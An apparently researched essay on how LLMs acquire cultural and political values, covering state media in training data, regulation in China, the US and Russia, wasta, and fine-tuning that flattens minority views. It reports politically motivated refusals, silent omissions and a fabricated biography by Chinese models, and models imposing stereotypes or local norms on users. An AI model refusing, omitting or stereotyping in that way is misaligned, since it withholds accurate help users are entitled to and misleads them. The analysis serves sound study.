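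State media of all kinds make up only 0.19% of the English pages, so this matters mainly for subjects that few other people write about. The share is far larger in small languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets alone supply about a tenth. A developer who wanted to align a model with Uyghur culture would have to start from that text or find a better source.

Ideology can also enter through the documents that many chatbots look up when answering, so cleaning the training data would not be enough either. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media as a source on a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles written for foreigners had the strongest effect.

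### How models judge political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model's politics also vary with where its developer is based. The researchers asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in up to six languages. They first asked each model only to tell them about the person. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They had labelled each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, and they averaged the ratings for each cause.

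Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were particularly critical of opponents of the Chinese state. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were much more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes both the language and the developer's country, so it overstates the effect of either one.

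Three of the models came from projects that aimed to serve a particular region. Teuken, from Germany, was meant to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and Jais and Silma were built for Arabic. The main axis of the researchers' map runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Teuken's answers in French and Spanish were far towards the progressive end, and Jais and Silma were at the conservative extreme. There is little other evidence about deliberate regional alignment, but these results cover only three fairly small models, and building a model for a language isn't the same as giving it the values of the people who speak it.

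Developers within one country also differ. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures while xAI's Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more internationally minded than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. A company's outlook and intended customers therefore seem to matter as well as its nationality.

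The study's title claims more than its method can show. A company's location goes together with the languages in its training data, the people who rate its models' answers and the laws it obeys, and any of these could produce the pattern without the creators' own beliefs playing a part. The two-step rating is also flawed, because two models could write the same description of an activist and rate it differently if one treats "dissident" as praise and the other as criticism.

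A later test found no effect of the developer's country. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models formed one cluster left of the parliament's centre, and the differences between countries could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87). The leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same Swiss party did.

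The two results may differ because the studies asked about different subjects. Barmettler asked, in German, about matters in which the Chinese state has no interest, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Buyl and colleagues asked about the Chinese state's leaders and critics. A developer's country may influence a model's answers mainly on subjects that the country's institutions care about, and a general political questionnaire will then miss that influence.

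Barmettler's other experiment gives reason for caution about questionnaires of any kind. Eight leading models sided with the left on the questionnaire, but when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summary, they agreed most with centre parties. The language of the question also affects the answers, though usually less than one might fear. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models' broad political positions stayed fairly stable across English, Spanish and French, while their exact positions moved.

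### Wasta, a practice that people use and resent

Institutional beliefs can arise without a propaganda department. *Wasta* is an Arabic word for getting something through an intermediary and his connections. Ridge (2023), in *Wasta and Democratic Attitudes in the Middle East*, separates "good wasta", which gets people things they are entitled to, such as a renewed licence, from "bad wasta", which gets them things they aren't entitled to, such as a job they aren't qualified for. The same phone call to the same official can be either kind, depending on whether the person it helps is entitled to the result.

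In a 2018 survey by the Arab Barometer, a research network that polls the region, 59.7% of those who answered said that people often get jobs through wasta. Only 6.9% said this never happens. In Iraq, 95% of people say they often or sometimes need it to find work, according to Arab News. Arab Barometer's *Jordan Report* (2026) found that in October 2025, 76% of people in Jordan thought public-sector jobs required more wasta, and 77% preferred a public-sector job to a private one.

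Fewer people report using connections themselves. According to Transparency International's *Wasta*, in 2019, 54% of people in Lebanon, 39% in Palestine and 25% in Jordan had used them to get public services. Most of them said they would not have got the service otherwise.

Many of the same people disapprove of wasta. In the survey that Ridge analyses, 83% called it corruption when a government official provides wasta for relatives. The World Bank reports that 83% think using wasta to get any job is corrupt, but if that figure comes from the same survey question, the question covered only officials helping relatives. People may well object less to a neighbour who recommends someone for a job than to an official who hires a relative.

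Transparency International also quotes Mohammad, a 29-year-old with ten years' experience who sat a test for a government job. The other candidate was about 22. When he went back to ask about the result, she was sitting behind the desk, and he learned that a relative in another department had arranged it.

How a model aligned with local values treats wasta, the use of personal connections to get jobs or favours, depends on where its developer looks for those values. If the developer trains it on survey answers, the model should learn that favours for relatives are corrupt. If the developer trains it on the far larger body of text that shows what people and offices do, such as careers forums, letters of recommendation and records of past hiring, it will learn that a sensible applicant finds a contact inside the organisation.

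Suppose a graduate in Amman asks an assistant how to get a post at a ministry. An assistant that followed local practice would ask whom her family knows, draft a message to her uncle's former colleague and advise her not to count on the exam. This might be the best advice she could get. If the ministry also sorts applications with a model trained on its past appointments, that model may favour applicants who share family names or referees with people appointed before, and officials can say that a computer made the choice.

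Good advice to each user can leave most people worse off. Suppose a hundred people apply for ten posts at a ministry, and forty of them have a relative who could help. If nobody asks for help, everyone has a 10% chance. If all forty ask, and the ministry hires only from among them, each of the forty has a 25% chance and the other sixty have none. Anyone with a connection does better by using it, whatever the others do. An assistant that helps every user as well as it can would therefore push the ministry towards the second outcome, which is worse for the sixty without connections.

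The arithmetic also fits one of Ridge's findings. People who see a lot of wasta around them are more interested in democracy, which many of them associate with equal treatment. People who use wasta are less interested, apparently because they don't want to lose their advantage. A model trained on the practice would present advice that serves the forty as ordinary career advice.

An assistant that refused to discuss connections would not help the sixty much, because well-connected applicants don't need a chatbot to call an uncle. The refusal would also deny help to someone who can't renew her licence without connections. Ridge's distinction suggests a better rule, under which the assistant would help people get what they are entitled to and tell them frankly how hiring works, but would not help them take a post from someone better qualified. The hard cases are in between, such as a well-qualified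 candidate who gets the job through a cousin.

None of these sources tested an assistant on requests for wasta, so the argument relies on survey findings about the practice. It also exists outside Arab countries. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

### Developers are institutions too

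An official who hires his cousin may feel that he has done his duty to his family rather than acted corruptly. The theory of institutional logics, from research on organisations, tries to explain such conflicts. An institutional logic is a set of practices, symbols and beliefs from which people learn what counts as reasonable and proper behaviour. The theory distinguishes the logics of the family, the community, religion, the state, the market, the profession and the corporation. The official is applying the logic of the family, in which loyalty justifies a decision and the rules bind members of the household. But his job belongs to the state, where citizens' participation justifies a decision and the rules bind all citizens.

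*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, February 2026) applies the theory of institutional logics to AI developers. Developers choose people or another model to rate a model's answers. They also write the raters' guidelines, decide what to do when raters disagree, draw up the principles the model should follow and rank the risks it should avoid. Sarkar and Faik argue that none of these choices is purely technical, because each depends on what the organisation regards as a good reason.

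The table illustrates how three of the logics might guide a developer building a careers assistant for Jordan. The entries are not findings.

| Decision | Market | Profession | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates the answers? | The cheapest raters who pass a quality check | Experienced recruiters | People a ministry approves |
| What do the guidelines reward? | Answers that keep users satisfied | Good recruitment practice | Answers that fit law and policy |
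| Who settles disagreements? | The majority of raters | A senior recruiter | An official |
| Likely advice on wasta | Use it if it works | Rely on your qualifications | Apply through official channels |

The developer could hire only Jordanian raters for all three versions and call each version aligned with Jordanian culture. Hiring local raters doesn't determine whose values a model learns, because somebody still recruits, instructs and overrules them. In some countries the law also requires certain values, whatever the developer prefers.

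Sarkar and Faik suggest three ways to find out which logic a developer follows. An analyst can compare its decisions with the standard types of logic, count phrases typical of each logic in its documents ("return on investment" suggests a corporate logic, "fairness metrics" a professional one), or interview and observe the staff. Counting phrases is the easiest and probably the least reliable, since it measures how a company talks about its decisions. The other methods need access that few companies give. The theory is flexible enough to fit almost any decision after the fact, but it still provides useful questions to ask anyone who offers a "culturally aligned" model, starting with who wrote the guidelines.

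### Does the slant come from pretraining or post-training?

Waight and colleagues trace political slant to pretraining text. But Bladon and Bent found that most base models were nearly neutral about China and that post-training usually moved them towards their developers' side. A developer who wants to reduce the slant needs to know which explanation is right.

Research suggests that a left or right leaning can enter a model through both pretraining and post-training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, labelled samples of the mostly English data behind three families of open models. The pretraining data contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The two post-training datasets they examined, both for OLMo 3, contained less political text but had higher ratios, at 6.3 and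 4.5 to 1.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished model. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the model was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after fine-tuning. Each figure is based on only eight issues, so this difference means little, and the researchers stress that a correlation can't show that the data caused the stances.

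Post-training may make an existing lean easier to see, which would reconcile the findings. Base models answer erratically, so a slight lean can look like neutrality. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of the same models as judges of human perspectives. After post-training, the models' answers varied much less but had a larger systematic error. The researchers call this result only soft evidence about what each stage does.

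A simple equation helps to show how far this explanation can go. Write a model's preference for one side, in log-odds, as

preference after post-training = *k* × preference before + *a*,

where *k* is how much post-training amplifies an existing lean and *a* is what it adds. In Bladon and Bent's test, the Chinese model Yi 1.5 went from −0.47 to −0.72, which a *k* of about 1.5 would explain with nothing added. But Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 to +2.91, and amplification can't turn a negative number into a positive one. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, where Qwen's starting value is +0.04, *k* would have to be about 73. Either Alibaba's post-training added a preference for China, or the base model had one that the test couldn't detect.

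The second possibility is plausible because the tests covered different subjects. Bladon and Bent used invented incidents and left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Waight and colleagues asked about the leaders and institutions that state news covers every day. A base model could easily be neutral about invented incidents but slanted about the Communist Party.

The pretraining experiment also shows that a slant can survive ordinary post-training, since Waight and colleagues post-trained every version of Llama before questioning it. But that post-training was in English and was not designed to correct answers about Chinese politics. Training aimed at those answers might have done more to reduce the slant, since fine-tuning quickly changed models' stances on immigration in the work of Bhatia and colleagues.

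Pretraining probably gives a model most of its associations, such as which leaders go with which achievements. Post-training affects how firmly the model takes sides and can add new preferences. In the general-purpose models researchers have tested, the two stages can bias a model in different directions, as when an American company post-trains a model pretrained on a lot of Chinese state news. A developer who deliberately aligned a model with one country would probably use that country's web text for pretraining and its citizens as raters, so both stages would tend to bias the model in the same direction.

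## What happens when governments specify a model's values?

A government can also state which values a model should follow, and China, Russia and the United States have each written such rules. People can read written rules and object to them, which is an advantage over the habits of newspapers and ministries. But officials choose the values, and they may choose ones their people don't share.

### Official values and popular ones

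China's "core socialist values" are twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including democracy, freedom, harmony and patriotism. A 2022 Russian presidential decree lists traditional values, including patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Most people in either country would probably endorse most of these words. They disagree about what the words require, and each government keeps the authority to interpret them.

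A ministry that pays for care homes may read "a strong family" to mean that the daughter whose mother forgets her medicines has a duty to take her mother in. Other citizens may value family just as much and conclude that the state should pay for a carer. A model trained on the ministry's reading would present one side of a budget dispute as national tradition.

Surveys sometimes show a gap between the values a government states and those its people hold. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, Russia lies towards secular values and material security, which fits poorly with a priority of the spiritual over the material. A government can fairly reply that it is stating ideals, as schools and churches do, and that these need not match the average citizen's views. But a model trained on the government's list then follows its hopes for Russians, which are not evidence of what Russians think. Surveys are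 also an imperfect check, because people in a country that punishes dissent may hide their opinions from interviewers.

Calling a policy "culture" makes it harder to dispute. Citizens can criticise a policy for costing too much or not working, but once the government describes it as part of the nation's culture, domestic critics seem disloyal and foreign critics seem to be imposing their own values. Small Wars Journal's *AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) argues that Russian military publications have treated the formation of values as a battlefield since at least 2014. If values are a matter of defence, disagreement can look like help for an enemy. American officials speak of "neutrality" instead of culture, but this is similarly hard to dispute because hardly anyone wants to argue for a biased model.

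### China's condition for serving the public

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires those who provide or use generative AI to "adhere to the core socialist values". It also forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They do not cover research, or business uses that never reach the public.

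According to The Decoder, an earlier draft would have required a government safety review for every model and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final version dropped the fines and limited the review to services for the public. Regulators can still punish a company under other laws or order it to suspend a service.

The technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* sets out what a provider should show in its safety assessment. The provider draws up lists of test questions and samples the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers in the general test must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should refuse. On a list of questions it should answer, which has to include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, it must refuse no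 more than 5%. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps this approach.

The limit on refusals rules out what would otherwise be a company's safest course, a model that declines to discuss Chinese politics at all. The model has to say something about many political subjects, and the assessors have to find what it says acceptable.

### The American condition for selling to the government

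*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant its answers towards ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

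The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the Federal Register text calls one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. The order's reach is narrower than China's, though. The White House text says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore both principles.

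Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). His guidance requires documents from vendors but sets no score that a model must reach. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, guidance for users and a way for them to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. The last item could reveal whether a vendor had adapted its model to China's rules.

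If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it. The Pentagon has since issued contract templates. In a memo of 20 October, it told buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

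The wording has since softened. The order gives DEI as its example of a dogma, but Vought's statement of the principle omits the example. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, drafted a clause that again named DEI as a dogma, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). After two rounds of comments, the GSA removed most references to the principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors now have to make only "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers.

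That clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It also lets the government test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. A contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

How strict the clause is depends on what officials count as ideological. For example, a model might tell a personnel officer that employers call back applicants from some ethnic groups less often than applicants from others with identical résumés. If the research supports the statement, the truth-seeking principle protects it. A company with a large contract at stake may still train its model to avoid the subject, and if it sells the same model to everyone, the public will get the cautious version too. This is a prediction based on incentives, since the clause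 has been in force for only a few weeks and nobody could have measured much of an effect yet.

### Russia's condition for state support

Russia's president signed a law on AI in July 2026 (Interfax, 2026), and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The law's principles include "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", alongside human rights and technological independence. According to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), the phrase drew questions during drafting but remained in the final text.

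The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. It creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national", and models in either must comply with Russian legislation and traditional values. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that developers in these categories can receive state support, and that the law does not ban other models, including foreign ones.

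BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) describes Russia's check of AI models against traditional values as voluntary. A model that a testing laboratory approves would become eligible for state support, including government purchases. On 30 November 2026, TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reported that the digital ministry had published draft rules for the check. The requirement is law, but the procedure for proving compliance is still a draft.

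A voluntary check can become compulsory in practice. From March 2027, the Russian government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list may be broader. A company would then have to pass the check to supply a ministry, and later perhaps a hospital or school. Systems already running by March 2027 have until September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia.

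### Language, supply and values in sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a state builds or controls to depend less on foreign suppliers. Its supporters often talk about language, independence and national values together, although a country can have any one of these without the others.

Russia's law sets requirements for both technological independence and values. A sovereign model must consist entirely of Russian components, while a national model may include foreign ones under an open licence. Both must run in Russian data centres. An industry source told the Russian outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national, according to Meduza. However, bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all of Russia's major AIs rest on foreign models. If so, a developer could take a foreign model, adjust its answers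 in post-training and pass the values check as a national model. The state would then control the model's values but still depend on foreign technology.

Singapore's SEA-LION project focuses mainly on language, producing open models for South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Its developers also want the models to understand the region's cultures. Several versions build on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. This is a cheap way to serve speakers whom large companies neglect, but it does little to reduce dependence on those companies, and the resulting models may inherit political leanings from the base models.

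India's government-funded BharatGen goes further towards independence. Indic languages make up a large share of its training data, but that share measures only language coverage. Hindi text can be for or against the government or caste, so a model can handle Hindi well without favouring any particular view of either.

Values are more prominent in Saudi Arabia's AI project. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and advertised its fluency in Islamic culture, values and heritage. The advertising doesn't make clear whether fluency means knowing what Muslims believe or judging by one official account of those beliefs. Even with a great deal of money, Humain still relies heavily on American chips.

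Control over values is by far the cheapest of the three. A country that wants its own chips and data centres needs billions of dollars, whereas Bhatia and colleagues found that a modest amount of fine-tuning quickly changed models' stances. The fear that a foreign company might cut off access is a good reason to host models at home, but it is no reason to test whether they respect traditional values.

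### What Chinese models refuse to answer

The best evidence of what government control does comes from China, whose rules are the oldest. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five non-Chinese models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the questions many times. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for the GPT and Llama models. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate.

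Censored training text could explain some of this, since a model can't reproduce information missing from its training text. But the Chinese models held back more even when the questions were in English, which has plenty of critical writing about Chinese politics. This suggests that companies trained or filtered their models to avoid the subjects. The comparison can't show how much of that the law required and how much came from cautious managers. Several of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are well out of date.

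The refusals concern a narrow range of subjects. Chinese models still answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, so the requirement to uphold core socialist values appears to have changed what models say about the state without giving them the moral outlook of the Chinese public. A regulator who cared mainly about culture would presumably have worried at least as much about the models' moral answers as about what they say about the state.

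### Required silence and required falsehood

Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that make a model omit something from laws that make it assert something false. Their example of the first kind is the European "right to be forgotten", which requires search engines to remove certain links about a person. They accept that developers will obey laws of this kind, and ask them to do so honestly. They say a developer should read the law as narrowly as it can and tell the user when it has affected an answer. If the law forbids telling the user, the developer should publish a general description of what it omits in each country.

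Requiring a model to assert falsehoods is worse than requiring it to omit facts, because it can't comply honestly. The model can often avoid lying by refusing to discuss the subject, which is only an omission. But if the law requires the model to answer, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

Article 4 of China's measures mostly prohibits content, and a model can comply with a prohibition by refusing to answer. The limit on refusals partly removes this option. A model can still give an accurate and inoffensive answer about the founding of the People's Republic, but if a user asks whether China is a democracy, the official answer may be the only acceptable one. The Chinese rules therefore require silence on some subjects and create pressure to answer on others, though the published text does not prescribe particular false statements.

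The American rules require truthfulness and allow partisan judgements that the user can see, so as written they do not force a model to stay silent or say anything false. The danger is that companies will leave out true statements that an official might call ideological, without telling users. In Russia, the effect depends largely on how the laboratories score refusals. Russian law has punished "false information" about the armed forces since 2022, and a model can comply by declining to discuss the war in Ukraine. But if the laboratories count a refusal as a failure to respect "historical memory", another value in the 2022 decree, the model would have to take the official side.

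Omitting information can do as much harm as giving false information. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a user who gets a short answer that skips the important event has no such warning. Omissions can also lead to false answers that no censor would have ordered. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, probably because it had too little information about him and made something up.

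### The case for democratic control

Someone has to decide how a model handles contested questions, and at present it is mostly the staff of a few companies, whom voters did not choose and cannot dismiss. An elected government is accountable for its choices, because courts can strike down its rules, the opposition can campaign against them, and the next government can repeal them. Democracies already decide what state schools teach and what doctors must tell their patients, and few people would rather leave those decisions to textbook publishers and drug companies. A country with no AI company of its own has even more reason to legislate, because otherwise foreign firms will decide for its people.

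The GSA's clause shows some of this working. Officials published drafts, companies and lawyers objected, and the wording they objected to most is largely gone. Companies also publish their principles, and some invite comments, but a user who dislikes the result can only switch to another company. Like any buyer, governments also have the right to say how their own tools should behave, much as they tell civil servants to keep party politics out of official letters.

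Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee good norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. That is true, but a company's private procedure isn't fair and doesn't guarantee good norms either. They also point out that training on "aggregate preferences" means training on the preferences of whichever people a company paid for ratings. If anything, this strengthens the case for elected control.

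A more serious difficulty is that voters increasingly use these models to find out what their government has done. If the government decides how models describe its record, it influences the judgement of the voters who are supposed to keep it in check. Rules about how models discuss a president, a war or a ruling party raise this problem directly. It hardly arises with a law on whether a hiring model may consider nationality, because applicants and employers see the results, argue about them and vote accordingly.

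The argument also applies only where voters can remove the people who write the rules. China has no competitive national elections. Russia's parliament passed its AI law through all three readings in two days, and the authorities there jail opponents of the war. Trump won an election, but he set the American principles by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Voters and courts can still hold him to account for an instruction that models admit uncertainty. They would find it much harder to police a test for "unsolicited ideological content" if the government chose the questions, graded the answers and kept both secret.

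## Who inside a culture loses when a model is aligned with it?

If a developer ignored governments and matched a model to what a country's people say in surveys, some of those people would still lose. An internal minority consists of people who belong to a culture but differ from its majority or its official spokesmen. It may be a recognisable group, such as a religious community, or just the people who hold the minority view on one question, as nearly everyone does on some question.

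### A country that splits 70 to 30

Suppose a survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they agree that grown children should take ageing parents into their homes. In one country, 70% answer 9 and 30% answer 2, so the average is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. A developer could match a model to the average (rounded to 7), to the majority's answer, or to the full distribution. The table shows how far the model's answer would typically be from a user's own.

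| Target | Model's answer | Distance from a majority user | Distance from a minority user | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Always 7 | 2 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Majority answer | Always 9 | 0 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Full distribution | 9 in 70% of conversations, 2 in 30% | 2.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Minority users do worst under the majority target, which never gives their view. Yet it has the smallest average distance from users' views, because it matches 70% of them exactly. This is also the highest rate of exact agreement, compared with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% for the full distribution. A developer who scores models person by person therefore has a reason to prefer a model that ignores the minority.

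As in the earlier example about divorce, nobody gives the average as their answer. In a conversation, a model that answers 7 might advise taking the mother in, with some sympathy for a daughter who would rather not.

A model that matches the full distribution of views gives the minority's view in its fair share of conversations, but who hears it is random. The daughter with the forgetful mother could get one answer on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday. The distribution is more useful when she asks what people think, because the model can tell her that about seven in ten would expect her to take her mother in and three in ten would not.

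### What cultural fine-tuning does to the range of answers

Cultural fine-tuning often starts from survey records. The developer turns each record into examples that contain a description of the respondent, a survey question and the respondent's answer. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer for that description. With enough examples from the 70-to-30 country, a model could learn to give the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But if the developer then sets the model to always pick its most probable answer, it will never give the minority's answer.

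In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including China, Jordan, Nigeria and the United States. They trained each model on all the countries together, using 20 people per country, and tested it on 80 others from each. Every model's answers moved closer to people's, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but also covered a narrower range.

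| Measure | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers given as people from different countries (0 to 100) | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 3.9–10.0 |
| Number of options used per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |
| Share of answers matching the most common human answer | 50% | 39–42% | 48–58% |

In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma 2 trained without the American and Australian data, the difference between countries fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so a Jordanian and a New Zealander would have got practically the same answers. The model still came 2.2 points closer to people's answers, for the same reason that the majority target does well in the table above.

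When asked how often people attend religious services, the tuned models leaned heavily towards the most common of seven options, which 39% of people had chosen. On some questions with ordered options, they settled on a cautious answer instead. When asked about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all of them always answered "not trust very much", although 54% of people had answered "somewhat". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a safe choice that is close to most opinions. That can't be the whole explanation, because an option chosen by more than half of people is always the closest to everyone on average.

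To explain the narrowing in general, they propose that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, so fine-tuning compresses many cultures' values into a few internal dimensions and loses the rarer ones. They recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons active before fine-tuning were still active afterwards, and the newly active set was less than half the size of the old one. They don't present this as proof of the cause, and a model that gives everyone the same answer might use fewer neurons for that reason alone.

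The tests used only each model's most probable answer, so they would not have revealed whether a model had learned a 70-to-30 split. The untrained models' answers varied more when measured the same way, so the training did narrow them. But the study measured differences between countries, not disagreement within one, and a model trained on a single nation might behave differently.

More random sampling may not restore the variety. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without cultural fine-tuning. Each rated emotions such as pride and guilt as an American, a Mexican or a Chilean would, 190 times for each question. The ratings were so uniform that the statistical test from the original study of 598 people did not work, and increasing the randomness helped little.

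Zhang and colleagues also looked at the Nigerian group that the models matched worst. They write that fine-tuning worsened the match in every model family, but their figures show this only for the versions trained without American and Australian data. With all 14 countries included, three of the six models matched the group worse after fine-tuning and three better. Qwen 2.5's match fell the most, from 51.5 to 37.6.

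### Gaps between groups in Singapore

Even when a prompt names only a nationality, the model's answers represent some people of that nationality better than others. Yao and colleagues found that when models answered as a typical member of a community, their answers came closer to some of its subgroups than to others. The favoured subgroups varied between communities and sometimes between models.

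A developer might therefore train a model on subgroups. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tried this with the World Values Survey answers of 2,012 people in Singapore. They divided the respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone and in pairs, and took each subgroup's most common answer to 214 questions as the correct one. The subgroups differed most over religious values and least over trust and social ties. When asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich to support the poor, people over 65 most often answered 10 out of 10, while those aged 25 to 34 most often answered 5.

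GPT-4.1 predicted the most common answers correctly 57.4% of the time. On combinations such as "Malay Muslim" that the training had left out, seven smaller open models averaged 45.0% before fine-tuning and 62.4% afterwards. The gain hardly carried over to written answers. When another model compared these with GPT-4.1's, the smaller models won only about one percentage point more often after fine-tuning than before.

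Whether the gaps between subgroups narrowed depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues expressed each gap as

(best subgroup's score − worst subgroup's score) / best subgroup's score.

The average gap in accuracy fell from 0.240 to 0.179, but the gap in error size, measured relative to the largest error, rose from 0.280 to about 0.336.

Even the worst-matched group gained from the training. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the largest error both before and after training, but it fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale. The gap between them and the best-matched group also narrowed, from 0.081 to 0.070, though it grew as a share of their own error, from 26% to 33%. Their accuracy rose less than that of any other group in this comparison.

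A subgroup has minorities too. If an older Malay disagrees with most older Malays, this method treats that person's answer as an error, and the better the training works, the less often the model gives that answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their target may silence such people. Smaller groups would reduce the problem, but a survey soon has too few respondents in each one, and the researchers already had to exclude groups with fewer than 30.

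### When a person differs from the group

Models also predict an individual's values from a profile. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, social position and immigration status of 1,000 survey respondents, and had the models answer 55 questions as each person. For five of the seven models, the profile improved the match with the person's own answers. The correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 for the larger Llama 3.1, but only from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1.

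The researchers also checked whether the model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. GPT-5.1's answers were closer in 80.8% of cases. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of a random member of the same group, the figure was about 50%.

The comparison overstates the models' fault. Someone who knows only a stranger's age and education can do no better than guess the group's typical answer, and such guesses would nearly always be closer to the centre than a real person. The harm comes when the model treats the guess as knowledge of the user. This defence does not apply to the smaller Qwen 2.5 model, because the profile made its answers less accurate and still pulled 69.4% of people towards their groups.

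Replacing the profile with a conversation weakened the pull toward the stereotype in all seven models, to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's match with individuals also fell, to 0.539 after career advice and 0.574 after investment advice, both below its score with no information. Most of the conversations were synthetic, and a chat about investments may reveal little about someone's religion. The profiles gave a continent rather than a country, so the study's evidence about national cultures is indirect.

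Naming a country can by itself strongly affect a model's advice. In the audit by Jeripity Venkata, advice to users who stated their nationality was 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations more collectivist than advice to unlabelled American users, depending on the model. Some of this gap reflects the choice of comparison group. Still, a woman who mentions that she is Indian while explaining why she rejects an Indian custom may get advice that leans towards the custom.

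*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether six models would follow a local norm or a conflicting personal preference, such as waiting for the host at an Indian dinner or starting while the food is hot. Mistral nearly always chose the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred otherwise. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. The models were more lenient about preferences based on identity or health than those based on habit or convenience, so a dissenter may need a strong reason for a model to take their side.

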